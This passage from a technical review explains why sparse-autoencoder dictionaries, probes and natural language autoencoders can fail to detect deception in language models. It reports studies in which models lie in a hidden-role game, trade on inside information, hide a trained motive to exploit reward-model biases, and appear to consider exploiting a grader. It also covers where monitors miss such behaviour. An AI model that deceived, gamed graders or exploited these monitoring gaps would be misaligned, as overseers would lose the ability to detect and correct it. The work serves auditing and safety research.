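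A wider dictionary learns nine latents. Three of them involve deceiving, and a labeller who reads the passages they fire on might reasonably call them "perjury", "bluffing about price" and "infidelity". None of the nine represents deceiving in general, so a search of the labels for "deception" finds nothing, although the model still has the same direction for deceiving and uses it in the same way.

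The nine latents also fail in a new setting. Suppose the model deceives a user about whether its code passed a test. The activation contains the deceiving direction and the direction for programming, a fourth setting. The perjury latent computes ReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = 0, and the other two deception latents also output 0. The general latent in the narrow dictionary would have fired at full strength.

We can combine this with the frequency rule. Suppose that a certain kind of deception appears on 6 of every 10 million tokens, divided equally among the three settings, so that each combination appears on 2. These numbers are made up, but the thresholds are those of the Claude dictionaries:

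| Width | General latent | Latents for each setting | Search for "deception" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Too rare | Too rare | Finds nothing |
| 4 million | Present | Too rare | Finds it |
| 34 million | Replaced | Present | Finds nothing |

The last row assumes that the general latent splits completely, but the rule for frequencies does not predict when that happens. If it does split completely, an auditor who switches from the middle dictionary to the widest one to be thorough would go from the right answer to the wrong one.

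### Why a wider dictionary is not always safer

Real dictionaries are messier than this, but tests on them also show no steady improvement with width. Leask and colleagues measured how well the single best latent in each GPT-2 dictionary could detect a known property, such as the sentiment of a review or the language of a text. The effect of width was irregular and varied across the eight datasets.

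In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared more than 200 dictionaries of seven types. Widening the dictionaries from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents made the reconstructions more accurate and the latents easier to describe, but for most types it also made a concept harder to isolate in a small group of latents. In one test, they trained a classifier to recognize people's professions from data in which profession and gender were correlated. They switched off the latents most closely tied to gender and checked whether the classifier became better at identifying profession alone. This worked less well in most of the wider dictionaries, as one would expect if gender had been split among many latents.

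Part of the decline may have occurred because the wide dictionaries were less fully trained, since all the dictionaries were trained on the same amount of text. Karvonen and colleagues did check whether the wide dictionaries did worse only because twenty latents are a smaller share of a larger dictionary, but the decline remained when they varied the number of latents they switched off.

A narrow dictionary is no refuge, because its general latents may be impure. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied a dictionary with a single latent and data with two features, where the second appears only together with the first. In one of their settings, the first feature is present alone on 30% of inputs and both are present on 10%. The ideal latent would represent the first feature and ignore the second. If the latent's direction is tilted by an angle θ from the first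 feature towards the second, the expected squared error is

0.3 sin²θ + 0.1 (1 − sin 2θ)

The error is smallest at an angle of about 17 degrees, where it is 30% lower than with the pure latent. Training therefore rewards the dictionary for mixing in some of the second feature. Chanin and colleagues found the same effect in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. It was much stronger below a width of about 4,000 but was still present at 65,536. A general "deception" latent in a narrow dictionary might therefore include part of a courtroom drama feature if the two often occur together, and an auditor could mistake one for the other.

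The number of latents that can fire at once also affects what a dictionary learns. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) varied this limit while keeping the width equal to the number of features in their artificial data. When they allowed 5 active latents but an average of 11 features were present, every latent became a mixture of features. This faulty dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, while one built from the true features had 4.88 under the same limit, so choosing by reconstruction error would have meant rejecting the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think that most commonly used dictionaries allow too few active latents.

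A missing deception latent may therefore turn up in a wider dictionary, because the concept was rare, or in a narrower one, because it had split. One reader of Bussmann and Leask's post comments that any single width will split some features too finely and miss others that are too rare. If an auditor finds a good deception latent at any width, that dictionary has one. If the auditor finds none at one width, trying only wider dictionaries addresses rarity but not splitting.

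### Nested dictionaries

The most widely tested remedy is to train several widths at once. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put small dictionaries inside larger ones, like Russian dolls. Their main dictionary for Gemma 2 2B had 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 also had to work as a dictionary on their own, and so did the first 6,144, the first 14,336 and the first 30,720. If x̂ₘ is the activation as rebuilt from only the first m latents, the main part of the loss is

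L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where the sum runs over the five sizes. The early latents cannot leave anything to the later, more specific ones, because they have to rebuild the activation without them.

In the example with acts and settings, suppose the innermost dictionary has room for six latents. If each latent stood for one combination of act and setting, the dictionary would fail to rebuild three of the nine combinations. If three latents stand for acts and three for settings, it can rebuild all nine. So the latent for deceiving remains, however many latents the outer dictionary adds.

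Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, work out when a general latent is worth having. In their model, k specific concepts are present at once, and each is the sum of a shared direction and its own direction of length α. With a penalty of λ for each active latent, a dictionary that has only the general latent beats one that has only the specific latents if

λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

If only one specific concept is present at a time, k is 1 and no penalty is high enough to preserve the general latent. Most scenes of deception probably have one setting, so this is the relevant case. If nested training keeps the general latent in place, the only remaining choice is whether to add a specific latent on top, which is worthwhile if λ is below α².

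Bussmann and colleagues compared their nested dictionaries with ordinary ones of the same width, with an average of 40 latents active per token. One test used a word's first letter, a general concept for which the right answer is always known. The ordinary dictionary split each letter across about three latents, while the nested one used a single latent. The nested dictionary also scored lower on feature absorption (0.05 versus 0.49), in which a general latent fails on cases that a specific one covers instead. In a separate comparison, meta-dictionaries explained 42% of the variance in the nested latents' directions and 55% in the ordinary ones', so the nested latents had less in common with one another.

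The nested dictionary accounted for slightly less of the variance in the activations (70%, compared with 72% without nesting) and took about 50% longer to train. Karvonen and colleagues found that nested dictionaries were the only type that got better at isolating concepts as they became wider. They are now in regular use. For example, *Gemma Scope 2*, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, uses nested training at widths of about 16,000 and 262,000, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026).

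Nesting does not help in every case. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, nested dictionaries often lost their advantage when more than 200 latents were active per token, and they had no advantage at removing gender from the profession classifier on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. Bussmann and colleagues saw no clear benefit on models trained to play chess and Othello. Chanin and colleagues point out that the inner dictionaries are narrow and therefore mix correlated features, so nesting reduces one fault but adds to another. Weighting the sizes differently in the loss improved the balance, but both faults remained.

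More recent results are also mixed. On artificial data with known features, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports that nested dictionaries matched the true features better than the other types did, even though they reconstructed the data poorly and many of their latents died when few could be active. *Tree SAE* (2026) notes that nested dictionaries could not fully recover a harder artificial hierarchy with correlated features, and that they do not record which general latent a specific one belongs to. An auditor who finds a "perjury" latent in a nested dictionary therefore cannot simply look up whether it belongs to a general deception latent.

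The protection also depends on the sizes researchers choose. If the innermost dictionary in the example had nine places instead of six, all nine combinations would fit, and the latent for deceiving could disappear again. Nesting also doesn't help with rare concepts, because the full width still limits how many the dictionary can cover. If the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet carried over to the wider Gemma 3 dictionaries, a concept would need to appear about 38 times in 10 million tokens to have an even chance of getting a latent, so the concept that appeared twice would be missing whether or not the dictionaries were nested.

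## When a dictionary lacks a feature but the model holds the information

A dictionary's latents depend on more than its width, and an auditor could try many dictionaries without finding a latent for deception in any. A more direct check is to apply a different method to the same activations. If a linear probe can read deception from them, the readout claim is false, whatever latents the dictionary has. Researchers have compared methods this way for several concepts, and more than once the second method found something the dictionary had missed.

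### Refusal and the choice of training text

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and in some models refusal depends heavily on a single direction in activation space. To find it, researchers average the model's activations at the end of many harmful instructions, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

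If they then remove this direction from the model's activations, the model refuses far less often. This makes r a good test for a dictionary, because researchers know that it exists and affects behaviour.

In 2024, a group of researchers trained two dictionaries on the middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small chat model. Both had 32,768 latents and learned from 400 million tokens, but one used general web text and the other used conversations with chatbots. For each dictionary, the researchers picked the k latents that differed most between harmful and harmless instructions and looked for the coefficients cⱼ that made this error as small as possible:

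‖r − (c₁d₁ + … + cₖdₖ)‖²

A single latent from the chat dictionary came closer to r than 32 latents from the web dictionary did. The chat dictionary's top latent fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal, and removing its direction reduced refusals slightly more than removing r itself. The top two latents from the web dictionary had no obvious connection to refusal. One often fired at the end of the assistant's replies, and the other fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

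The web dictionary had a latent for harm in general, which fired on words such as "bomb". But harmful instructions to a chatbot are rare in web text, so given the frequency threshold, we would expect no latent for them at this width. The training text mattered more than the model. A dictionary trained on the base model (the version before chat training) with chat text represented the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with web text. The researchers trained only one dictionary for each combination, so chance may explain some of the difference.

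### Harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a harder test in March 2025. They trained detectors to tell from the activations of Gemma 2 9B whether a user was asking for something harmful. They used 4,046 labelled requests for training, then tested the detectors on 1,014 further requests of the same kind and 3,850 of a different kind. They disguised some of the harmful requests and altered some alarming-looking ones to make them harmless. Because they kept certain disguises out of the training data, a detector that had learned only surface signs should have failed on the requests of a different kind.

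They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful request a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A dense probe, a linear probe that reads the whole activation, had an AUROC of 1.0 on both the training data and new requests of the same kind, and 0.999 on the different kind.

No single latent could fit even the training data. A probe that read about 20 latents could, and it did well on new requests of the same kind but distinctly worse on the different kind. The team had expected the opposite, because a probe with only a few latents has fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns. They suspected that the dictionary had been trained on too little chat, since its training text contained none of the model's own replies. Further training on chat data closed about half the gap to the dense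 probe.

An auditor searching this dictionary for a harmful-intent latent would therefore have found none that worked well, even though the model's activations separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly.

The team offers several explanations and suspects that more than one is right. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts that the model uses, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no small set of latents for it. It may also be a fuzzy category that depends on the values of whoever labelled the data, although it would then be surprising that the dense probe worked so well on unfamiliar requests. The dictionary may have learned the relevant concepts in a distorted form, or it may lack some of them. It may also have good latents for accidental patterns in the training data, so a probe restricted to a few latents could fit those patterns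 as easily as the real signal.

The model may have no feature for harmful intent if the first explanation is right, but it may well have one if the dictionary is at fault. The experiment does not settle this, but it counts against the readout claim in either case.

The dictionary did help the team find a flaw in their data. Only the harmless set of requests contained questions, and one of the latents that best separated the two sets seemed to respond to question marks. The team removed this difference and similar ones before training the final probes. Otherwise, a probe could have scored well partly by detecting punctuation. A high score shows that the activations contain information about harmful intent only if the examples differ in little else.

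### Information lost in reconstruction

A dictionary divides each activation x into a part that it rebuilds and an error e that it does not:

x = x̂ + e

A linear probe with weights w can draw on both parts, because

w · x = w · x̂ + w · e

A search through the latents covers only x̂, the rebuilt activations. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether this matters by also training probes on x̂ alone. On new requests of the same kind as the training data, the score fell by only about 0.002. On requests of a different kind, it fell by 0.048 with the original dictionary and by 0.039 with the dictionary trained further on chat. The 0.048 fall means that the probe went from misranking at most about 1 in 1,000 pairs of requests to misranking about 1 in 20.

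For familiar requests, nearly all the information was still in x̂, and single latents failed because it was spread over many of them. For unfamiliar requests, some of the information that made the dense probe reliable seems to have been in the error, where no search or labelling of the latents could have found it.

Overall figures for reconstruction can hide such losses. Suppose that a feature is present on 1 token in 1,000 and accounts for 1% of the variance when it is present. If the dictionary drops it completely, the share of the total variance that it fails to rebuild rises by about

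0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

or 0.001%. Two dictionaries could report the same accuracy to several digits although only one of them preserved the feature.

### Detecting deception from latents and from raw activations

The evidence against dictionaries is weaker for deception. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues mention an early test by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes on raw activations detected deceptive behaviour better than probes on latents. But *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) found little difference between the two kinds of probe on one layer of Gemma 2 27B, with a dictionary of 131,072 latents.

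Their training data included 1,000 examples from a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They then tested the probes on four other kinds of lie. To estimate how well a probe could do with the right training data, they also trained "ceiling" probes on half the examples of each kind and tested them on the other half. The ceiling probes did not read the lie itself. The researchers asked the model afterwards whether its last response had been deceptive, filled in "No" as its answer, and read the activations there. The AUROC scores for the simplest linear probe and the ceiling probe were:

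| Kind of lie | Linear probe, raw | Linear probe, latents | Ceiling, raw | Ceiling, latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Giving wrong answers in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

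The dictionary preserved most of the information these probes could use. But each probe used all the latents together, so the result does not show that any single latent represents deception.

The table also shows that a probe can fail badly on a kind of lie that was not in its training data. The failure was more extreme in another model, Mistral Small 3.1. On denials of hazardous knowledge, the linear probe scored 0.14 at an early layer and 0.13 at a later one, while the ceiling probes scored 0.94 and 0.95. Scores that far below 0.5 mean that the linear probe usually rated the lies as more honest than the truthful answers. An auditor relying on the linear probe would have concluded that the model was telling the truth, even though the model's activations soon afterwards clearly showed that it was lying.

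The remedy is to train on the right kind of lie, but auditors often can't. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argued that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as a model's own deception. A linear probe may also be too simple, or may read the wrong layer or token. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which is about detecting sabotage and unspoken deception, therefore also tests small neural networks and probes that combine several layers and many tokens. Moustafa and colleagues found that more complex probes helped only in some cases.

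Latents can still be worth using because they can make a probe easier to interpret. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) compares probes for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in two Gemma 2 models. The probe on latents was less accurate than the one on raw activations but easier to interpret, because a few latents had large weights and the rest had weights close to zero.

### Concepts wrongly reported missing from a base model

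Some researchers study what a model has learned in its later training by comparing it with its base model. If they find that only the chat model has a certain concept, they are making an absence claim about the base model. One tool for this is the crosscoder, a dictionary trained on two models at once. Each latent j has a single strength fⱼ(x) but two directions, one for each model:

base: Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ(base) + a constant

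chat: Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ(chat) + a constant

A crosscoder does not use a latent for the base model if the latent's direction for that model has shrunk to zero length. Earlier work called such latents "chat-only" and suggested that they represented concepts the model acquired in chat training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many of these concepts were already present in the base model.

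They traced the mistake to the sparsity penalty, which adds up the lengths of both directions, multiplied by the latent's strength. This causes two problems, and the first is that the penalty can erase a weak concept. Suppose that a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model, and that the penalty's weight λ is 0.4. If the crosscoder rebuilds the concept with strength a in the base model, that contributes

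(0.15 − a)² + 0.4a

to the loss, which is smallest at a = 0. For the chat model, the corresponding expression is (1 − a)² + 0.4a, which is smallest at a = 0.8. The crosscoder therefore keeps the concept for the chat model and drops it for the base model, where it becomes part of the error.

The second problem is that a crosscoder can represent one shared concept with two latents, one used only for the chat model and one only for the base model. The penalty for the pair is the same as for a single shared latent, so training does not favor the correct description. Minder and colleagues found such pairs whose latents pointed in exactly the same direction.

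To test the chat-only latents, they measured how much of each one was present in the base model's activations. They found the number β that made β fⱼ(x) dⱼ(chat) the closest match to those activations, and divided it by the corresponding β for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. They also computed the ratio separately for the reconstruction and for the reconstruction error, to tell the two problems apart.

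Most of the 3,176 latents that the standard crosscoder had labelled chat-only in Gemma 2 2B failed this test. A crosscoder that instead keeps only the most active latents and does not penalize length largely avoided both problems. One of its chat-specific latents fires when the user states something false.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents affected behaviour. They added latents from the chat model to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how close the output came to the chat model's normal output. With the better design, the half of the latents that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap over the first few tokens of a reply, while the other half closed 6%. But over whole replies, the crosscoder's reconstruction error accounted for at least as much of the chat model's behaviour as the latents did.

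An auditor might want to claim that a model first acquired deception in a particular stage of training. A crosscoder could give false support for that claim, and even the better design cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that has started to fire in new situations.

### Natural language autoencoders

A dictionary describes an activation using a fixed list of latents. A natural language autoencoder describes it in ordinary English, so a concept does not need an entry of its own. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built theirs from two language models that both started as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description z. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and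 tries to produce the original activation. The researchers train the pair to make the average error as small as possible:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. If the description leaves out something important about h, the reconstructor will have trouble recovering it, so training favours informative descriptions. But the loss does not require them to be true or even readable. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so the researchers first train both models on summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is accurate.

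They compared this method with a dictionary on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had a hidden motive. The model's training included documents about a fictional study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit those biases and hide this. AI agents then investigated the model with different sets of tools. Agents with the natural language autoencoder could discover the motive without access to the training data, but the dictionary did not reliably help. It had latents for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model.

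The comparison was not quite even. The researchers trained both tools only on general text, but the autoencoder began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the fictional study. In earlier work, agents had succeeded with a dictionary whose training text included the documents. The output of an autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, so this method depends on the choice of layer too.

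### Awareness of being graded

The most relevant case comes from an audit of a frontier model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) describes an investigation of grader awareness, which means the model represents that something will grade its work. This could matter for deception because a model that works to satisfy the grader may do things that look good but aren't what the user wanted.

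The researchers studied coding tasks from the model's training. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's output in each transcript, had a natural language autoencoder describe the activations, and had Claude judge whether the descriptions showed awareness of a grader. They found this awareness in many transcripts, though the model almost never expressed it in its visible text. Usually the descriptions only mentioned that a grader existed, but some suggested that the model was considering how to exploit it.

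Because these descriptions can be wrong, the researchers checked them with simple probes. They took the activation at the end of a short sentence saying that the assistant is writing code, and subtracted it from the activation at the end of a similar sentence that also mentioned training and grading. They then measured how closely the activations from the transcripts aligned with the direction of this difference. The alignment was stronger in the kinds of task where the autoencoder had found more awareness and, within those tasks, in the transcripts it had flagged.

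Anthropic also tried and failed to measure grader awareness with sparse autoencoders. It suggests that either the dictionaries lack the relevant latents or the procedure for interpreting latents is inadequate. It thinks both problems are probably related to the complexity of the concept, which combines several simpler ones, and that more targeted data might help. This wording is a good example for other reports because it attributes the failure to the dictionaries and the interpretation procedure.

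An audit that used only the dictionary would have missed a representation that was common in these transcripts. The researchers studied a different version of Mythos 5 from the one they released, so the rates may not apply to the released model. This does not affect the comparison between methods.

Some evidence suggests that complex concepts are especially hard to capture in a dictionary. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that training a dictionary to be sparse can favour simple cues that accompany a behaviour over the more varied behaviour itself. They examined latents that seemed to represent reasoning, in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Between 45% and 90% of these latents fired when the researchers inserted a few associated tokens into text that contained no reasoning. A latent that seems to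 represent deception might similarly respond to words that often occur near lies.

### How the descriptions can be wrong or incomplete

Natural language autoencoders often generate made-up claims. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records included a citation of a particular chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the theme of a passage were more reliable than claims about details, and that claims repeated across several tokens were more likely to be true. But they could check only claims about the text. It is much harder to verify claims about what the model believes or intends, and the verbalizer might also infer things that the activation does not contain.

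Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the training goal itself, because a description can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does, just as a nickname can identify someone without describing them accurately. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early result by Chalnev that fits this objection. Descriptions from a similar system identified the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

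Even when two methods find the same concept, they may give different results for where it is present. Anthropic used probes and a natural language autoencoder to measure whether Mythos 5 seemed to know it was being tested. Both measures were higher for more suspicious scenarios, but they were only weakly correlated across transcripts. They may capture different aspects of the same awareness, or one or both may be noisy.

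For absence claims, it matters more why a description fails to mention something. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives three possible reasons. The activation may not contain the information. It may contain the information, but mentioning it does little to improve the reconstruction, so training does not encourage the verbalizer to mention it. Or mentioning it would help, but the verbalizer has not yet learned how.

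The researchers found signs of the second and third reasons in autoencoders for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. As training continued, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to reveal how the model was solving a maths problem. The descriptions also became more likely to reveal a secret word that the researchers had trained the model to hide. For six of the secret words, the standard autoencoder did better on activations from an earlier layer than on those from the layer it was trained on.

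These autoencoders can nonetheless find information that the model does not report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English, using 32 wordings of the question. With almost every wording, the model did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essay.

Auditors can also miss information because they usually describe only a sample of activations, as each description takes about 500 tokens of output. In one evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the descriptions revealed this suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this happened mainly because they sampled only 50 tokens from replies that were thousands of tokens long. But even the descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion did not mention it, so sampling more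 tokens might not have been enough.

### Does the model use what the probe finds?

A defender of the dictionary could argue that these comparisons unfairly favour the probe. Researchers decide what "harmful intent" means, label examples accordingly, and train the probe to reproduce those labels. The probe may combine violence, profanity and other concepts into a category that the model never uses. The dictionary might have a latent for the model's own, slightly different concept of harm, which would describe the model better despite scoring worse on the researchers' labels.

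*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reviews two of the several tests researchers have developed for this problem. The first test trains another probe on labels assigned to words at random. If that probe does about as well as the original, the original may only have memorized which words go with which label. The second test removes the direction the original probe found and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. Only the second test shows whether the model depends on the direction.

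The refusal direction passes that test, since the model refuses much less without it. The objection therefore fails for refusal, and the web dictionary did miss something the model used. There is also causal evidence for grader awareness. When Anthropic suppressed directions for it in Mythos 5, the model was less likely to flag small decisions as judgement calls, draw attention to its own good conduct or announce that it had followed instructions. Its training reward also fell. Suppressing the directions mainly affected style, and Anthropic did not directly test whether grader awareness makes the model more misaligned.

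Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues did not report a test of this kind for harmful intent, so the objection remains open. A useful experiment would be to predict something the model does, such as whether it will refuse a request, instead of a label people have assigned. If a few latents predicted refusals of unfamiliar requests better than a dense probe did, that would suggest the dictionary contains the model's own concept.

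A causal test of a probe's direction also doesn't show which latents matter. Tiwari and colleagues studied a truth probe whose direction was already known to affect behaviour. Removing the 16 latents closest to that direction changed only 6.1% of the model's answers, while removing 16 chosen for both their closeness and how strongly they fired changed 17.6%. Some latents affected the probe more than the model. Removing latents that ranked high only for the probe shifted its reading by 24%, compared with 5% for latents that both the probe and the model relied on. So an auditor could remove latents, see the probe's reading change, and wrongly conclude that the model itself had changed.

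## When deception features exist but stay silent

An auditor may run a dictionary that has deception latents on a set of transcripts and find that none of the latents fires. How strongly this supports the conclusion that the model was not deceiving anyone depends on how reliably those latents fire when a model does deceive, which researchers seldom measure.

### Specificity and sensitivity

A short research note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) defines the two quantities involved:

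specificity = probability that the concept is present, given that the latent fires

sensitivity = probability that the latent fires, given that the concept is present

(Machine learning researchers usually call these precision and recall. In medicine, "specificity" means something else, the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears.)

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 transcripts, and the model deceives someone in 100 of them. A latent fires on 20 of the deceptive transcripts and none of the honest ones. Its specificity is 100%, and anyone who reads the passages where it fires will think it is an excellent deception latent. But its sensitivity is only 20%. Of the 980 transcripts where it doesn't fire, 80 are deceptive, or about 8%, which is only slightly lower than the 10% in the whole set. A latent that fired on 99 of the deceptive transcripts and none of the honest ones would also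 have a specificity of 100%, but only 1 of the 901 transcripts where it didn't fire would be deceptive. An auditor who knows only the specificity cannot tell these two latents apart.

Specificity is easier to measure than sensitivity, because researchers can collect passages on which the latent fires and read them. To measure sensitivity, they must find passages that contain the concept without using the latent to select them. Templeton and colleagues said it was hard to generate such text without bias. They made one basic check and left the rest to later work. In that check, their Golden Gate Bridge latent fired strongly on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

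Some work on probes does report sensitivity. In one test in *Telling FIBS*, models answered multiple-choice questions with an answer key in view, then had to say whether they would have given the same answer without it. The paper reports the probes' recall and false-positive rate at a fixed threshold. An auditor needs figures like these because AUROC does not depend on a particular threshold, so it does not show how many lies a monitor would miss in use.

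In the same test, the probes did better when the transcript included the model's earlier reasoning. But that reasoning mentioned the answer key in 98–100% of the deceptive cases and only 60–74% of the honest ones, so the probes may have been partly detecting those mentions rather than deception.

### How often latents miss their concept

The note in *Circuits Updates* tested latents that Templeton and colleagues had presented as good examples. For each concept, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the relevance of 160,000 snippets of text from 0 to 10. The researchers kept those rated 9 or 10 and checked whether the latent fired anywhere in them. The Golden Gate Bridge came up too rarely to test. The latents for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions did not fire on most of the relevant snippets. For example, the brain sciences latent did not fire on a passage about why nerve fibres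 fail to grow through scar tissue.

Other latents filled some of the gaps. One fired near the word "brain" in places where the brain sciences latent often did not, and a latent for the history of tourist attractions fired on every top-rated snippet about such places. But the latent that fired on the most transit snippets had no clear meaning. Anthropic's researchers concluded that the sensitivity of one latent is a poor guide to how well the whole dictionary captures a concept. They also could not account for every clear instance of a concept by combining latents they understood. Their informal report covered three latents, so it does not give a general rate.

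Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested thousands of latents in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each latent, they showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages on which the latent fired, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those made the latent fire. They did not use a written description of the latent, so a bad description could not lower the score.

In a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B with about 1 million latents, most of those tested scored well. But of the 1,347 that were easiest to interpret, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the new passages were poor imitations, human raters compared 62 that had failed to trigger a latent with passages that had triggered it. The raters judged 79% of the 62 indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for passages that had triggered the latent.

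Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries became wider, from 0.92–0.94 at about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 at 1 million. It also fell in nested dictionaries. An auditor who needs a wide dictionary to cover rare concepts therefore has to accept latents that miss more instances of their concepts.

Even 0.85 is probably too optimistic for a deception latent. Tian and colleagues left out latents that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and latents that often stopped firing when the researchers shortened the passage. These filters removed 79% of the latents in the 1-million dictionaries. They would probably have removed a latent for a rare kind of deception, or for one that depends on text the model generated several pages earlier.

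The new passages also closely resembled the old ones. A latent labelled "deception" might get a perfect score by firing on every betrayal in a novel, yet never fire on a false report about a software test. The note in *Circuits Updates* started from the concept instead of the latent's own examples, which may be why its results were so much worse. Treating a latent's silence as evidence against deception requires a test that starts from the concept, because the auditor wants to rule out deception in general, not just in passages like those on which the latent already fires.

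With artificial data, researchers can measure sensitivity exactly. *SynthSAEBench* describes a test with 16,384 known features and dictionaries of 4,096 latents, in which each latent counts as a detector for the feature it matches best. The score, F1, combines specificity P and sensitivity R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best dictionaries scored about 0.88, where a perfect detector scores 1, while linear probes trained on the right answers averaged 0.974. Every feature in this data is a single direction, as the theory behind dictionaries assumes, so the shortfall comes from the dictionaries, not from features with a more complicated shape. Letting more latents fire at once raised sensitivity but lowered specificity.

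### Deception latents during a lie

In *The Secret Agenda* (September 2025), four independent researchers looked at what deception latents do while a model lies. They adapted Secret Hitler, a party game in which players belong to hidden factions. Each model received a made-up record of earlier rounds, the role of Fascist Leader, and instructions to play ruthlessly to win. The other players then demanded to know its faction. The rules banned lying, but the next president could pardon a liar, and a model that told the truth would probably lose.

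All 38 models lied at least once. Grok 3 had the lowest rate, with 2 lies in 10 trials. When the researchers renamed the factions Snails and Slugs to remove the politics, all six models they tested still lied.

The researchers then examined some of the lies with public dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2. Latents automatically labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not fire in most of the examples. Only a latent labelled "secrecy in interactions" fired reliably. For most of these transcripts, an auditor who monitored only the other four could truthfully have reported that no deception latent fired.

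Turning more than 100 deception-related latents down or up did not stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying. The model kept claiming to be a Snail when it was the leader of the Slugs. The method worked on other subjects. For example, turning down a latent for bananas kept the model from mentioning them.

One possible explanation is that the labels describe talk about deception. A labelling model works from passages on which a latent fires, and in many of those someone mentions a betrayal or accuses someone of lying. The examples Templeton and colleagues give for their latent for biding one's time include several lines of dialogue about waiting for revenge. A lie contains no such talk. "I am a Liberal" is the same sentence whether it is true or false, so a latent could respond strongly to descriptions of deception and still not fire on a lie.

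The study is too small to establish this or any other explanation. The researchers ran between 2 and 30 trials per model, lost some of their records when a platform closed, and call their findings preliminary. The latents were labeled automatically, so a silent one may have been a good detector of something other than deception. The secrecy latent may have fired only because the game is about secret loyalties, in which case it would also fire on an honest confession. The steering result also does not rule out that the deception latents play a part in lying, since the model might have produced the same lie through other latents.

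As in the MASK example, the model may also have been only playing a role, and then a latent for sincere deception should not fire. But an auditor can't tell from the labels whether this is why the latents stayed inactive. Still, the study shows that latents labelled "deception" can stay inactive while a model asserts something that its instructions make false.

### Unlabelled latents and insider trading

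The same researchers got a more encouraging result when they ignored the labels. They wrote 149 prompts that tempted a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to trade on inside information, and sorted its responses by whether it made the trade, found the trade without making it, or refused. For each latent j, they then calculated

| mean of fⱼ when the model traded − mean of fⱼ when it refused |

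and picked out the latents with the largest values. On a two-dimensional map of the latents' activity, the trades and the refusals formed separate clusters. This happened with an unlabelled dictionary for the 70-billion model and with a labelled one for a smaller Llama model. In the labelled dictionary, the top latents included "securities market regulation", "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns". A search for "deception" would have missed all of them.

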